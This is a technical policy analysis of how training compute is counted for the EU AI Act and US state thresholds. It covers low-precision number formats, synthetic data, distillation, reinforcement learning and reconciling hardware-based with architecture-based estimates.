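The largest token count among the Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion. All three models would need more tokens than that to cross the threshold in pre-training, so pre-training alone probably leaves them below it. Using the total parameter count would put all three above the threshold after a few trillion tokens.

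### Number formats

A computer stores each number in a format with a fixed number of bits, which limits how many different values the format can represent. A floating-point format divides the bits into a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that specifies the value at that scale.

- BF16, a 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers a huge range with two or three significant digits, and many developers have used it as their standard training format.
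- E4M3, an 8-bit format, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in V3.
- E2M1, a 4-bit format, has two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent only zero and the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative.

Fifteen values are too few to train with directly, so groups of numbers share a scale factor. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the 4-bit format, each block of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale factor, and the whole table also has a 32-bit one. If the largest number in a block is 0.12 and the block's scale factor is 0.02, the computer stores 0.12 as 6. It would store 0.07 as 3.5, but the format lacks that value, so it stores either 3, which represents 0.06, or 4, which represents 0.08.

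Always rounding in the same direction would bias the training. NVIDIA therefore rounds the gradients (the values used to update the weights) up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. It also mixes numbers together before one of the multiplications to spread out unusually large values that would otherwise dominate a block.

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so a chip can do more multiplications per second. The H100, for example, is twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones.

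### How the laws count short numbers

The Commission states that developers should count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, as it does for 16-bit numbers. The architecture-based estimate needs no adjustment, because the formula depends only on the numbers of parameters and tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training took 6.6 × 10^24 operations in NVFP4, and would have taken the same number in BF16. Low-precision training adds some work for scaling and rounding, but this is tiny compared with the multiplications.

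The American laws also do not weight operations by precision, but unlike the European threshold, they include integer operations as well as floating-point ones. An integer format has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced. Chips can multiply 8-bit integers quickly, and a developer could in principle use them for most of its training, with a shared scale factor for each block.

In California those multiplications clearly count. A developer in the EU would have only a weak argument that they don't. Article 3(67) of the AI Act describes floating-point numbers as typically an integer scaled by an exponent, which comes close to describing a block of integers that share a power-of-two scale. The article also covers any operation "involving" floating-point numbers, and the scale factors would normally be floating-point. Excluding the integers would also defeat the purpose of the threshold.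 Still, the American wording avoids the dispute by adding the words "integer or" before "floating-point operations".

Both definitions are too broad if taken literally. The EU definition includes assignments, so it would count storing a value as well as calculating one. The other includes integer operations, which a computer also uses to keep track of memory addresses and loop counters. No published method counts assignments or this bookkeeping. The sensible reading is that the laws mean only the arithmetic on the model's own numbers.

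### Choosing a peak speed

For the hardware-based method, the number format matters a great deal. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, out of 2.788 million for the whole of its training. The chip was the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in these formats. An outsider who assumes the Commission's 50% utilisation gets these totals:

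| Peak speed used | Operations per second | Estimate at 50% utilisation | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | 4.7 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 trillion | 9.5 × 10^24 | 17% |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 9% |

Using the 8-bit dense peak speed gives almost three times the architecture-based count, even though it is the natural choice for a model trained mainly in 8 bits. At 53% utilisation, it would put DeepSeek-V3 over the EU threshold. The 16-bit peak happens to give a closer estimate because its lower speed partly offsets a utilisation figure that is too high.

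The implied utilisation is low partly because no run uses low-precision numbers throughout. DeepSeek kept attention and some other sensitive steps in higher-precision formats. The gap between the formats also grows with newer chips, some of which also have a 4-bit mode. According to the model card for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026), most of the weight tables use NVFP4, while others stay in BF16 or an 8-bit format. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists the exceptions, which include the last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the prediction heads and the embeddings.

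For a mixed run, the right peak speed depends on how long the chips spend in each format. If a share f of the operations uses the short format, the combined peak is

H = 1 ÷ (f ÷ H(short) + (1 − f) ÷ H(long))

If a chip is four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, and 70% of a training run's operations are in 4 bits, the combined peak is 2.1 times the 16-bit speed. The other 30% of the operations, in 16 bits, take 63% of the time even if the chip runs at its peak throughout. An estimator who used the 4-bit peak for the whole run, with a utilisation figure measured against the combined peak, would overstate the total compute by a factor of 1.9.

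A developer that has measured its achieved speed avoids this problem. Outsiders usually don't have that figure, so they should rely on the architecture-based estimate unless there is a published breakdown by format.

### Results from 4-bit training

Two years ago 4-bit pre-training was mainly a research topic, but NVIDIA has now used it for complete models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in 8 bits and once in 4. The 4-bit version's prediction error stayed close to the 8-bit version's, with a small gap late in the run. Test scores matched except in coding, where the 4-bit version scored slightly lower. Switching to a format with more bits for the last part of training narrowed the gap in prediction error.

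NVIDIA then used the format for Nemotron 3 Super, over 25 trillion tokens, and for Ultra, which it calls the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training to its knowledge. There is no 16-bit twin of Ultra to compare it with. Instead, the company took checkpoints after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16 and continued each for 74 billion tokens. The average difference in prediction error was below 0.4%. By the end of the branches it was 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. (The three branches took about 7 × 10^22 operations, which the Commission's rules allow NVIDIA to leave out as diagnostic work.)

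These branches are an indirect test. Each one started from weights produced by 4-bit training, so it can't show what a model trained in 16 bits from the beginning would have achieved. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports a period of instability in the run, but switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

As Nemotron 3 Super trained, a growing share of its gradients came out as exactly zero, reaching 7% of parameters by the end of pre-training. In a comparison on the smaller Nano model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training over the same number of tokens, and the number fell back to normal when NVIDIA switched formats. Very small gradients are apparently rounded to zero. A developer could exclude only about 2% of the computation by arguing that operations ending in zero didn't contribute to a parameter update, because the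 zeros make up 7% of the weight gradients, and calculating those gradients is a third of the computation.

Evidence from outside NVIDIA's own production runs is more limited. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training recipes on medium-sized dense and mixture-of-experts models. It doesn't establish that its conclusions hold for larger production runs, post-training or other 4-bit formats.

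Training in 4 bits is also different from converting a finished model to 4 bits, which makes the model run faster but doesn't reduce the compute already used to train it. In NVIDIA's published tests, Ultra scored 71.9 before conversion and 69.7 after on a set of software problems, and 87.0 before and 87.9 after on a set of science questions. If a developer trains the model further to recover lost performance, that training counts toward the total.

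### Weighting operations by bit length

US export controls on AI chips do adjust for precision. They rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its dense peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its 8-bit mode gives the same result (1,979 × 8). Without this weighting, a chip's rating would depend on which format its maker chose to advertise. The older A100 is rated at 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the main control level of 4,800.

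Legislators could weight training compute in the same way, for example by counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This would make hardware-based estimates easier, because chip-hours would give about the same weighted total whichever format the developer used. The total would also follow cost more closely. A developer with 5 million H100-hours that achieves 40% of peak speed in either format can perform 7.1 × 10^24 operations in 16 bits or 1.4 × 10^25 in 8 bits for the same money. If all operations count equally, only the 8-bit run crosses the EU threshold.

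But the developer of the 8-bit run has trained on twice as many tokens, or trained a model twice as large, and the evidence suggests that it keeps nearly all of the benefit. In the Nemotron 3 Ultra results, error was 0.4% higher with 4-bit training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports fits in which error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.065 to 0.074. At that rate, a 0.4% higher error is equivalent to losing 5 or 6% of the compute. A 4-bit operation would then be worth about 94% of a 16-bit one, whereas bit-length weighting would count it as a quarter. The 94% is only a rough guide, because the exponents come from other models and the 0.4% from short branches, but the increase in error would have to be many times larger to justify a quarter.

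If operations were weighted by bit length, a developer could perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations almost entirely in 4 bits and report little more than 6 × 10^24. The threshold would become more lenient as low-precision methods improved. The developer would also have to decide which bit length applies when chips multiply 4-bit numbers, rescale them with 8-bit factors and add up the results in 32 bits.

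Weighting operations by precision suits export controls because those controls limit what a chip could do for any buyer. For a threshold meant to track a model's capability, it is better to count all operations equally. Regulators could still ask developers to report the share of operations in each format alongside the total, since anyone checking the total against chip-hours needs those shares to choose the right peak speed.

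## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

A developer that applies 6ND to its pre-training tokens leaves out every forward pass that has no backward pass. These passes used to be a small part of the work. Now models write much of the text that other models train on, grade answers, and supply predictions for smaller models to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model also writes its own practice material. An estimator can count nearly all of this with two rates:

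- A model that reads or writes a token without training on it performs about 2 operations per active parameter.
- A model that trains on a token performs about 6.

Attention to earlier tokens increases compute by the same proportion as in ordinary training on texts as long as the answers. For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions, the increase is about 17% for answers of 32,768 tokens.

### Generated text

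A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token takes one forward pass. If a model with N active parameters writes G tokens, the operations come to

C = 2 × N × G

The model also uses compute to process the prompt, at the same rate per token as for writing the answer. If it writes several answers to one prompt, the software can usually process the prompt once and reuse the results.

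Generating a sample takes as many operations whether the developer discards it or keeps it. In the European Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, each sample is 1,000 tokens long, and the developer trains a model of the same size on the 10 samples once. The last column shows the same calculation for 50 million prompts.

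| What the developer counts | Operations for one prompt | Operations for 50 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the 10 kept samples (6ND) | 6 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Training, plus writing the 10 kept samples | 8 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Training, plus writing all 100 samples (the Commission's rule) | 2.6 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The correct total is more than four times the 6ND figure. If the model that generates the text is the same size as the model trained on it, and the developer trains on each sample once, generation takes more operations than training when the developer keeps less than a third of the samples. The compute used for generation grows in proportion to the size of the generating model.

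Choosing the best samples may also take compute. If another model of the same size reads and grades all 100 samples, it performs 2 × 10^16 operations, as many as generating them took. The Commission mentions only the forward passes that "generate the data", so a developer could argue that the rule excludes grading. The better reading is that grading counts, because the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and selection makes the data useful.

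The same question arises when a model filters ordinary web text. Scoring 50 trillion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 10^23 operations, equal to the EU's lower threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute as data preprocessing. The Commission doesn't mention it. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI points out that developers also use models to build whole practice environments. The environments for Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, included tool specifications, tasks and grading rubrics.

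Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% of its pre-training compute, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data. OpenAI has not published that model's parameter count, so a developer in this position knows G but has to guess N.

A developer that buys a finished dataset may not know G either, because the seller may not disclose how many samples it rejected. Suppose the dataset contains 100 billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating the samples took 2 × 10^23 operations if the seller kept one in ten, and 2 × 10^24 if it kept one in a hundred.

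The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, addressed this problem in its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. It proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates where precise information was impractical to obtain. That passage does not appear in the final guidelines. Under the final guidelines, providers should still document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and their overall estimate should, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A developer that doesn't know the rejection rate for bought data can't honestly claim that accuracy if such data makes up a large part of the total.

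### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model can train on text the parent model writes, or on the probabilities the parent model assigns to every possible next token in existing text. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that actually came next.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and was trained with 3% of the compute used to train the parent.

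Suppose a developer has a dense parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using the parent's probabilities for each token.

| Work | Formula | Operations | EU cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's own training | 6 × N(parent) × D(parent) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Leave out |
| Parent's forward passes | 2 × N(parent) × D(small) | 8.0 × 10^24 | Count if the parent writes private training text; unclear if it only supplies probabilities |
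| Smaller model's updates | 6 × N(small) × D(small) | 2.4 × 10^24 | Count |

Updating the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Adding the parent's forward passes brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold for systemic risk. If the parent is more than three times as large as the smaller model, its forward passes take more operations than the smaller model's own training.

The Commission doesn't say whether these passes count when the parent generates no text. It excludes only the compute "used to train" parent models, and its general rule suggests that the passes count because the smaller model learns directly from them. Erben and colleagues would also count them. A developer that left them out would have to argue that probabilities are not synthetic data, although they serve the same purpose.

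The parent model's forward passes can account for most of the compute used in distillation, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super may be an example. In its distillation stage, the model's own passes took about 7.6 × 10^22 operations to process 1 trillion tokens. If the parent was Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, the parent's passes took another 1.1 × 10^23.

Sometimes the same forward passes help to train several models. A developer can save the parent's probabilities and use them to train several smaller models, or train the parent and a smaller model together. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and "codistilled" at least one of them. The Commission gives no rule for dividing shared passes among models. Under its general rule, each model's total would include all of the shared passes, because they contributed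 to each model.

The parent's training is excluded only if the developer uses the parent's outputs but not its weights. If the developer makes the smaller model by cutting layers out of the parent and then distils the parent into what remains, the smaller model starts from the parent's weights. The rule on reused weights then adds the parent's 3.6 × 10^25 operations to the total.

The Commission adds that the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this would let a developer leave out a model's own training if the model had learned from its own earlier outputs, which contradicts the rule that all parameter updates count. The sensible reading is that the developer doesn't have to count the same training twice.

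### Whether the parent's training should count

The AI Office's April 2025 draft proposed counting the compute used for activities carried out as part of training or "directly feeding into" it, such as synthetic data generation, and for training earlier models whose parameters a developer combined or reused. It did not mention distillation or parent models. Casper and colleagues took the draft to support counting the compute used to train parent models. That reading was possible, since a parent's outputs feed into training, but the draft required counting only the compute used to generate those outputs. In July, the Commission explicitly excluded the parent's training compute.

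Casper and colleagues call the omission of parent models the "distillation loophole". Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek used as a parent. The budget covers only V3's own training, which took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

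DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on V3's pre-trained base, and an earlier, internal version of R1 wrote reasoning examples for V3. If the internal version also started from V3's base, adding all of its training compute to V3's total would count V3's pre-training twice.

In that case, the compute missing from V3's total is mainly the internal model's reinforcement learning. The amount is unknown, but Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Applied to V3's pre-training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, that ratio gives about 6.6 × 10^23. The quoted total therefore omits a substantial amount of compute, but probably much less than training a complete second model would require.

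Double counting is also the best general reason to exclude a parent model's training compute. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model distils it into a phone model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The phone model's own training takes 6 × 10^21 operations, well below even the EU's lower threshold. If the parent's training counted, the phone model's total would exceed 3.6 × 10^25, and the EU would presume that it carried systemic risk. The EU would presume the same of every other model distilled from that parent, however small.

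A developer may also not know the parent's history. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. Several of those models may have had parents of their own. Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They exempt open resources partly because records of how those resources were made are often inconsistent.

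Erben and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how much of a parent model's training to attribute to the smaller model. Even if researchers could measure how much the parent improved the smaller one, they would have no reliable way to convert that improvement into operations.

American state law provides little guidance on any of this, and California's definition has no separate rule for distillation. The parent model's training happens before the smaller model's training run and produces a different model, so the most natural reading leaves it out of the count. It is less clear whether the parent's forward passes count, especially when they happen during the run.

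The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This avoided having to add the two models' operations together, and the cost condition excluded very small models. The amended act is modelled on California's.

Leaving the parent's training compute out of the total is the better rule, because including it would subject many weak models to duties meant for strong ones. But the parent's size is useful evidence of what a distilled model might be able to do. A regulator could ask the developer to name the parent and report its training compute on a separate line, with a note if the figure is unknown.

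### The parts of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model usually attempts each task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A reward model or an ordinary program, such as one that tests code, scores the rollouts. The developer then updates the model so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely.

Many methods also use a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained. The developer can compare the two models' probabilities to keep the new one from drifting too far from the old. Some methods add a value model, which predicts an answer's score before the answer is complete.

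In the table, N is the active parameter count of the model being trained, R is the number of tokens it generates, and U is the number of tokens it trains on, including repeats. In the example, all the models have 100 billion active parameters, R and U are both 5 trillion, and the method uses no value model.

| Work | Formula | Operations in the example | EU cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 2 × N × R | 1 × 10^24 | Count as private synthetic data, though the Commission doesn't name rollouts |
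| Updates | 6 × N × U | 3 × 10^24 | Count |
| Reference-model passes | 2 × N(reference) × U | 1 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| Reward-model passes | 2 × N(reward) × R | 1 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| Training a reward or value model | 6 × N(auxiliary) × D(auxiliary) | Not included | Leave out |
| Tools, ordinary software | Running time × achieved speed | Very small | Unclear |
| Tools that are themselves models | 2 × N(tool) × tokens read and written | Not included | Unclear |

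The rollouts and updates together take eight operations per parameter per token. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same figure to compare training methods in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, counting two operations for generating each rollout token and six for the update.

The unclear items can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If pre-training and fine-tuning took 5 × 10^24 operations, rollouts and updates bring the total to 9 × 10^24, and the reference-model and reward-model passes raise it to 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission excludes the *training* of reward models but doesn't mention running them. Its general rule again suggests counting the reward-model passes, because without the scores the model would have nothing to learn from. Reference-model passes also feed directly into the update, so a cautious developer would count both.

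The count for the EU's lower threshold is narrower because it covers only operations that directly contribute to parameter updates. On a strict reading, it would include only the 3 × 10^24 operations used for updates. California's definition lists reinforcement learning among the later stages that count. Rollouts are an essential part of reinforcement learning, so they are easier to include under that law than training text written beforehand.

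One developer has published a compute count that includes the scoring of model outputs. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models built from openly available ones, applies the Commission's hardware-based formula. The count for each reinforcement learning stage includes 32 chips that ran a language model as a judge. The totals are 4.60 × 10^23 and 1.63 × 10^23 operations. If neither model carries systemic risk, the developer probably counted more than it had to.

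The totals matter because the developer modified other firms' models. Both exceed 3.3 × 10^22 operations, the fixed limit that applies when the original model has no systemic risk and the modifier can't estimate its training compute. But the larger model appears to start from Qwen-3.5, which has 17 billion active parameters. If Qwen-3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The limit would then be a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^24, and the modification would be well below it.

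R and U can differ widely. In the training system that Song and colleagues describe, incorrect answers to right-or-wrong tasks receive a weight of zero and have no effect on the update, so a developer could skip the training passes for them. If 30% of the rollout tokens belonged to correct answers, the updates in the example would take 9 × 10^23 operations instead of 3 × 10^24. The rollouts would still take 10^24 operations because the model has to generate the incorrect answers too, and the Commission counts discarded samples. A developer may also train on the same rollouts several times, which increases U but leaves R unchanged. Developers therefore need separate logs for tokens generated and tokens trained on.

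Tools take a lot of time but usually few operations. If a code test runs for a minute on an ordinary processor at 100 billion operations per second (an assumed round figure), it uses 6 × 10^12 operations. The 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^15 operations to write a 10,000-token answer, more than 300 times as many. The AI chips may sit idle during the test, which lowers their utilisation but adds no operations.

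Processing the text that a tool returns can take more compute than running the tool. If a search returns 20,000 tokens of documents, the model reads them at two operations per parameter per token, then processes them again in the update, even though the developer doesn't score them. The count should include these tokens as well as those the model wrote. If a tool runs another language model, that model's compute should be counted separately, which may be hard if another company operates it.

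### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B

The compute needed to generate training data varies greatly between methods. For the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Erben and colleagues estimate about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose a move and 10^11 to train on it, so training accounts for less than 0.2% of the total. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 540, which is closer to three.

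Before each move, the program ran about 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, most of them with a forward pass through its network. A full training pass takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass, so the expected ratio is 1,600 ÷ 3, or about 530.

A language model that searched through many possible continuations before choosing each step would have a similarly high ratio of search compute to parameter-update compute. The Commission's cumulative total would include the search as generation of private data. But under the narrow meaning, a developer could argue that only the updates count and report a total hundreds of times smaller.

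Preference training for Tülu 405B is at the other extreme. The Allen Institute for AI built this model on Llama 3.1 405B and trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and trains the model to favour the better answer more strongly than a reference model does. DPO needs no separate reward model during this training.

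The institute obtained the answers from a pool of other models and from the reference model itself, and had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade them. Erben and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token for the updates and two for the reference model's probabilities. With 150 million tokens, this gives

8 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^8 ≈ 4.9 × 10^20

or about 0.001% of the roughly 4 × 10^25 operations already spent on the original model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this improvement marginal, but note that such methods can strongly affect particular abilities that bear on systemic risk. A regulator could therefore have reason to ask about a stage that hardly changes the total.

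They include the reference model's probabilities because these are useless for training any other model. They leave out the work of writing and grading the answers, because a developer could reuse those for other models. Under the Commission's rule, that work would count if the answers were private, but the institute publishes its training data. Counting the work would make little difference here, because having the 405-billion-parameter model write twice as many tokens as the institute trained on would have added only 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

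### The growing share of post-training

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, used to take little compute. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues assume 9,000 fine-tuning steps, each with 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. That gives 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1% of pre-training compute. The batch size is a guess, and the estimate omits the compute used to generate answers that Meta then rejected.

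Reasoning models changed the proportions. The published figures use different bases, so the table states what each one measures.

| Model | Post-training compute | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 1% of pre-training | Estimate for fine-tuning only |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | Probably less than 10% of pre-training | Guess for reasoning training, assuming that o1 started from GPT-4o |
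| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | About 20% of pre-training, or 17% of the combined total | Estimate for reinforcement learning |
| Experimental models with 50 to 680 million parameters (2026) | 20 to 28% of the combined total | Best split in a fitted model |

Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 20% as much compute as pre-training, which is about 17% of the two combined. The gap between these two measures is small here, but it grows as reinforcement learning's share rises. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, it equals 100% of pre-training compute but 50% of the combined total.

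The last row comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits a formula for how best to divide a compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for the smallest model to about 28% for the largest, though a developer could choose a somewhat different split and get similar results. These models are hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, and the result describes the most efficient split, not industry practice.

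In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, if reasoning training used 10% as much compute as pre-training in a model family, it would catch up in about five months. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast, because once it takes up most of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Still, Epoch AI thought it could soon make up most of the total. No developer of a leading model appears to have published a share for 2026 that would confirm this.

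The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. Song and colleagues mix ordinary text, selected data and reinforcement learning rollouts in a single training process, and report better results than separate stages achieve with the same total compute. A developer that adopts this method can still count its operations, because the number per token depends on what the model does with that token. But the share of compute it reports for post-training would depend on how it labelled the data.

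A forecast based on pre-training alone is therefore no longer enough. In April 2025, the AI Office still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of training compute and expected developers to estimate pre-training compute before the main run. If the estimate fell below the threshold, developers were to keep monitoring their total compute through the later stages.

If work after pre-training adds 1% to the compute used in pre-training, a model stays below the threshold of 10^25 operations as long as its pre-training takes less than about 9.9 × 10^24. That limit falls to 8.3 × 10^24 if the later work adds 20%, and to 5 × 10^24 if it doubles the total. Nemotron 3 Ultra used 6.6 × 10^24 operations in pre-training, so it would cross the threshold if its other countable work took a little over half as many.

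## Comparing the two estimates and reporting a figure

When a developer estimates its training compute from the model's architecture and from its hardware records, the two estimates rarely match. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

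That standard deviation is large for an average of 1.4. If each ratio divides the larger estimate by the smaller, every ratio is at least 1, and ratios between 1 and 2 with that average can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. So the two estimates must have differed by more than a factor of two for at least one of the 23 models. Most of the pairs were probably close and a few far apart. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, which doesn't seem to hold for this sample.

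### Finding the cause of a gap

The developer should first check that both estimates cover the same work. An architecture-based estimate for pre-training will always fall short of chip-hours that also include reinforcement learning. If the coverage matches, the size of the gap often points to the mistake:

| Hardware-based estimate compared with the other | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About a third higher | The utilisation figure includes recomputed activations |
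| About twice as high | The peak speed is for sparse arithmetic or a shorter number format |
| Two to three times as high | The utilisation figure is the busy time from a monitoring tool |
| Higher by some other amount | The chip-hours include other models, evaluations or idle time, or the token count leaves out repeats |
| A tenth or less | The architecture-based estimate uses all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model |
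| Lower by some other amount | Part of the work ran on another company's chips |

If none of these explains the gap, Erben and colleagues advise replacing 6ND with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the architecture, sequence lengths and training procedure.

Close agreement doesn't prove that both estimates are right, because they may leave out the same item. They also agree almost automatically if the developer calculated its utilisation from the architecture.

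### The Commission's Model H

One of the European Commission's own examples shows how large an innocent gap can be. The Commission doesn't name the eight models it used to justify the 10^23 threshold, but it describes Model H as a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on 80-gigabyte H100s. The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists the same number of hours on the same chip, so the two are almost certainly the same model. At the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, the hardware-based estimate is

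370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.50 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23. The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion pre-training tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22

The second figure is slightly more than a tenth of the first and falls below the threshold. The gap is just short of the tenfold difference that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

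Attention explains little of the difference between the two estimates. In a model of this size with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, attention to earlier tokens adds about 22% to the architecture-based estimate at a sequence length of 8,192, raising it to 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Distillation could explain more, because Meta trained the model partly on the output probabilities of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Passing all 9 trillion tokens through both would take 1.4 × 10^24 operations, twice the Commission's estimate. But the card lists this work separately from training, at 86,000 chip-hours for the whole Llama 3.2 family. Even at the H100's full 16-bit speed, the 70B model could have processed only about 2.2 trillion tokens in that time. Meta therefore either ran the 70B model on only part of the data or counted some of the time spent running the larger models as training hours.

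The best clue is the 3-billion-parameter model on the same card, which has 2.6 times as many parameters (3.21 billion) but took only 24% more hours (460,000). If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the extra 1.98 billion parameters added 90,000 hours, or about 45,000 per billion. At that rate, the smaller model's parameters account for only 56,000 of its 370,000 hours. The other 314,000 hours would then not depend on the model's size.

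The 56,000 hours imply a utilisation of 33%, which is normal, while the full 370,000 hours imply only 5%. Two models are weak evidence for a fixed overhead, and Meta doesn't say what would cause one. The chips may have spent the other hours loading the parents' saved probabilities, running the parents during training or waiting for data. In any of these cases, 50% is far too high a utilisation to assume for the model's own training, and 6ND gives a better estimate of the operations that updated its parameters.

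Pruning complicates the legal result because Meta made the model by cutting parts out of a larger trained model, then used distillation to recover the lost performance. Meta doesn't name the larger model in the card. If it was Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta trained that on 15 trillion tokens, the earlier training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That would need about 500,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the 370,000 hours couldn't include it.

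Since the Commission treats a provider's further work on its own model as development of the same model, the updates to the larger model arguably count too:

| Work counted for Model H | Operations | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Training after pruning, by 6ND | 6.6 × 10^22 | No |
| The same, with attention | 8.1 × 10^22 | No |
| Training before and after pruning, if the original was the 8B model | 7.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
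| The Commission's estimate from chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes |

The Commission probably reached the right result by accident. A developer could still dispute the third row, because the Commission's explicit rule on inherited weights refers only to the cumulative total.

Correcting Model H to 6.6 × 10^22 would hardly weaken the case for the 10^23 threshold, because the median of the eight examples would fall only from about 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. The threshold was 10^22 in the consultation draft, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, and both estimates exceed that. Now that the threshold is ten times higher, more developers of small commercial models need a careful estimate. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it.

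### Averaging the estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two numbers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 3.79 × 10^25 from 6ND and the 4.39 × 10^25 from chip-hours give

√(3.79 × 4.39) × 10^25 ≈ 4.08 × 10^25

This rule stops a developer from reporting only the lower estimate. If one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other gives a figure 1.4 times as high, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. The geometric mean also treats the two methods symmetrically, since it differs from both estimates by the same factor.

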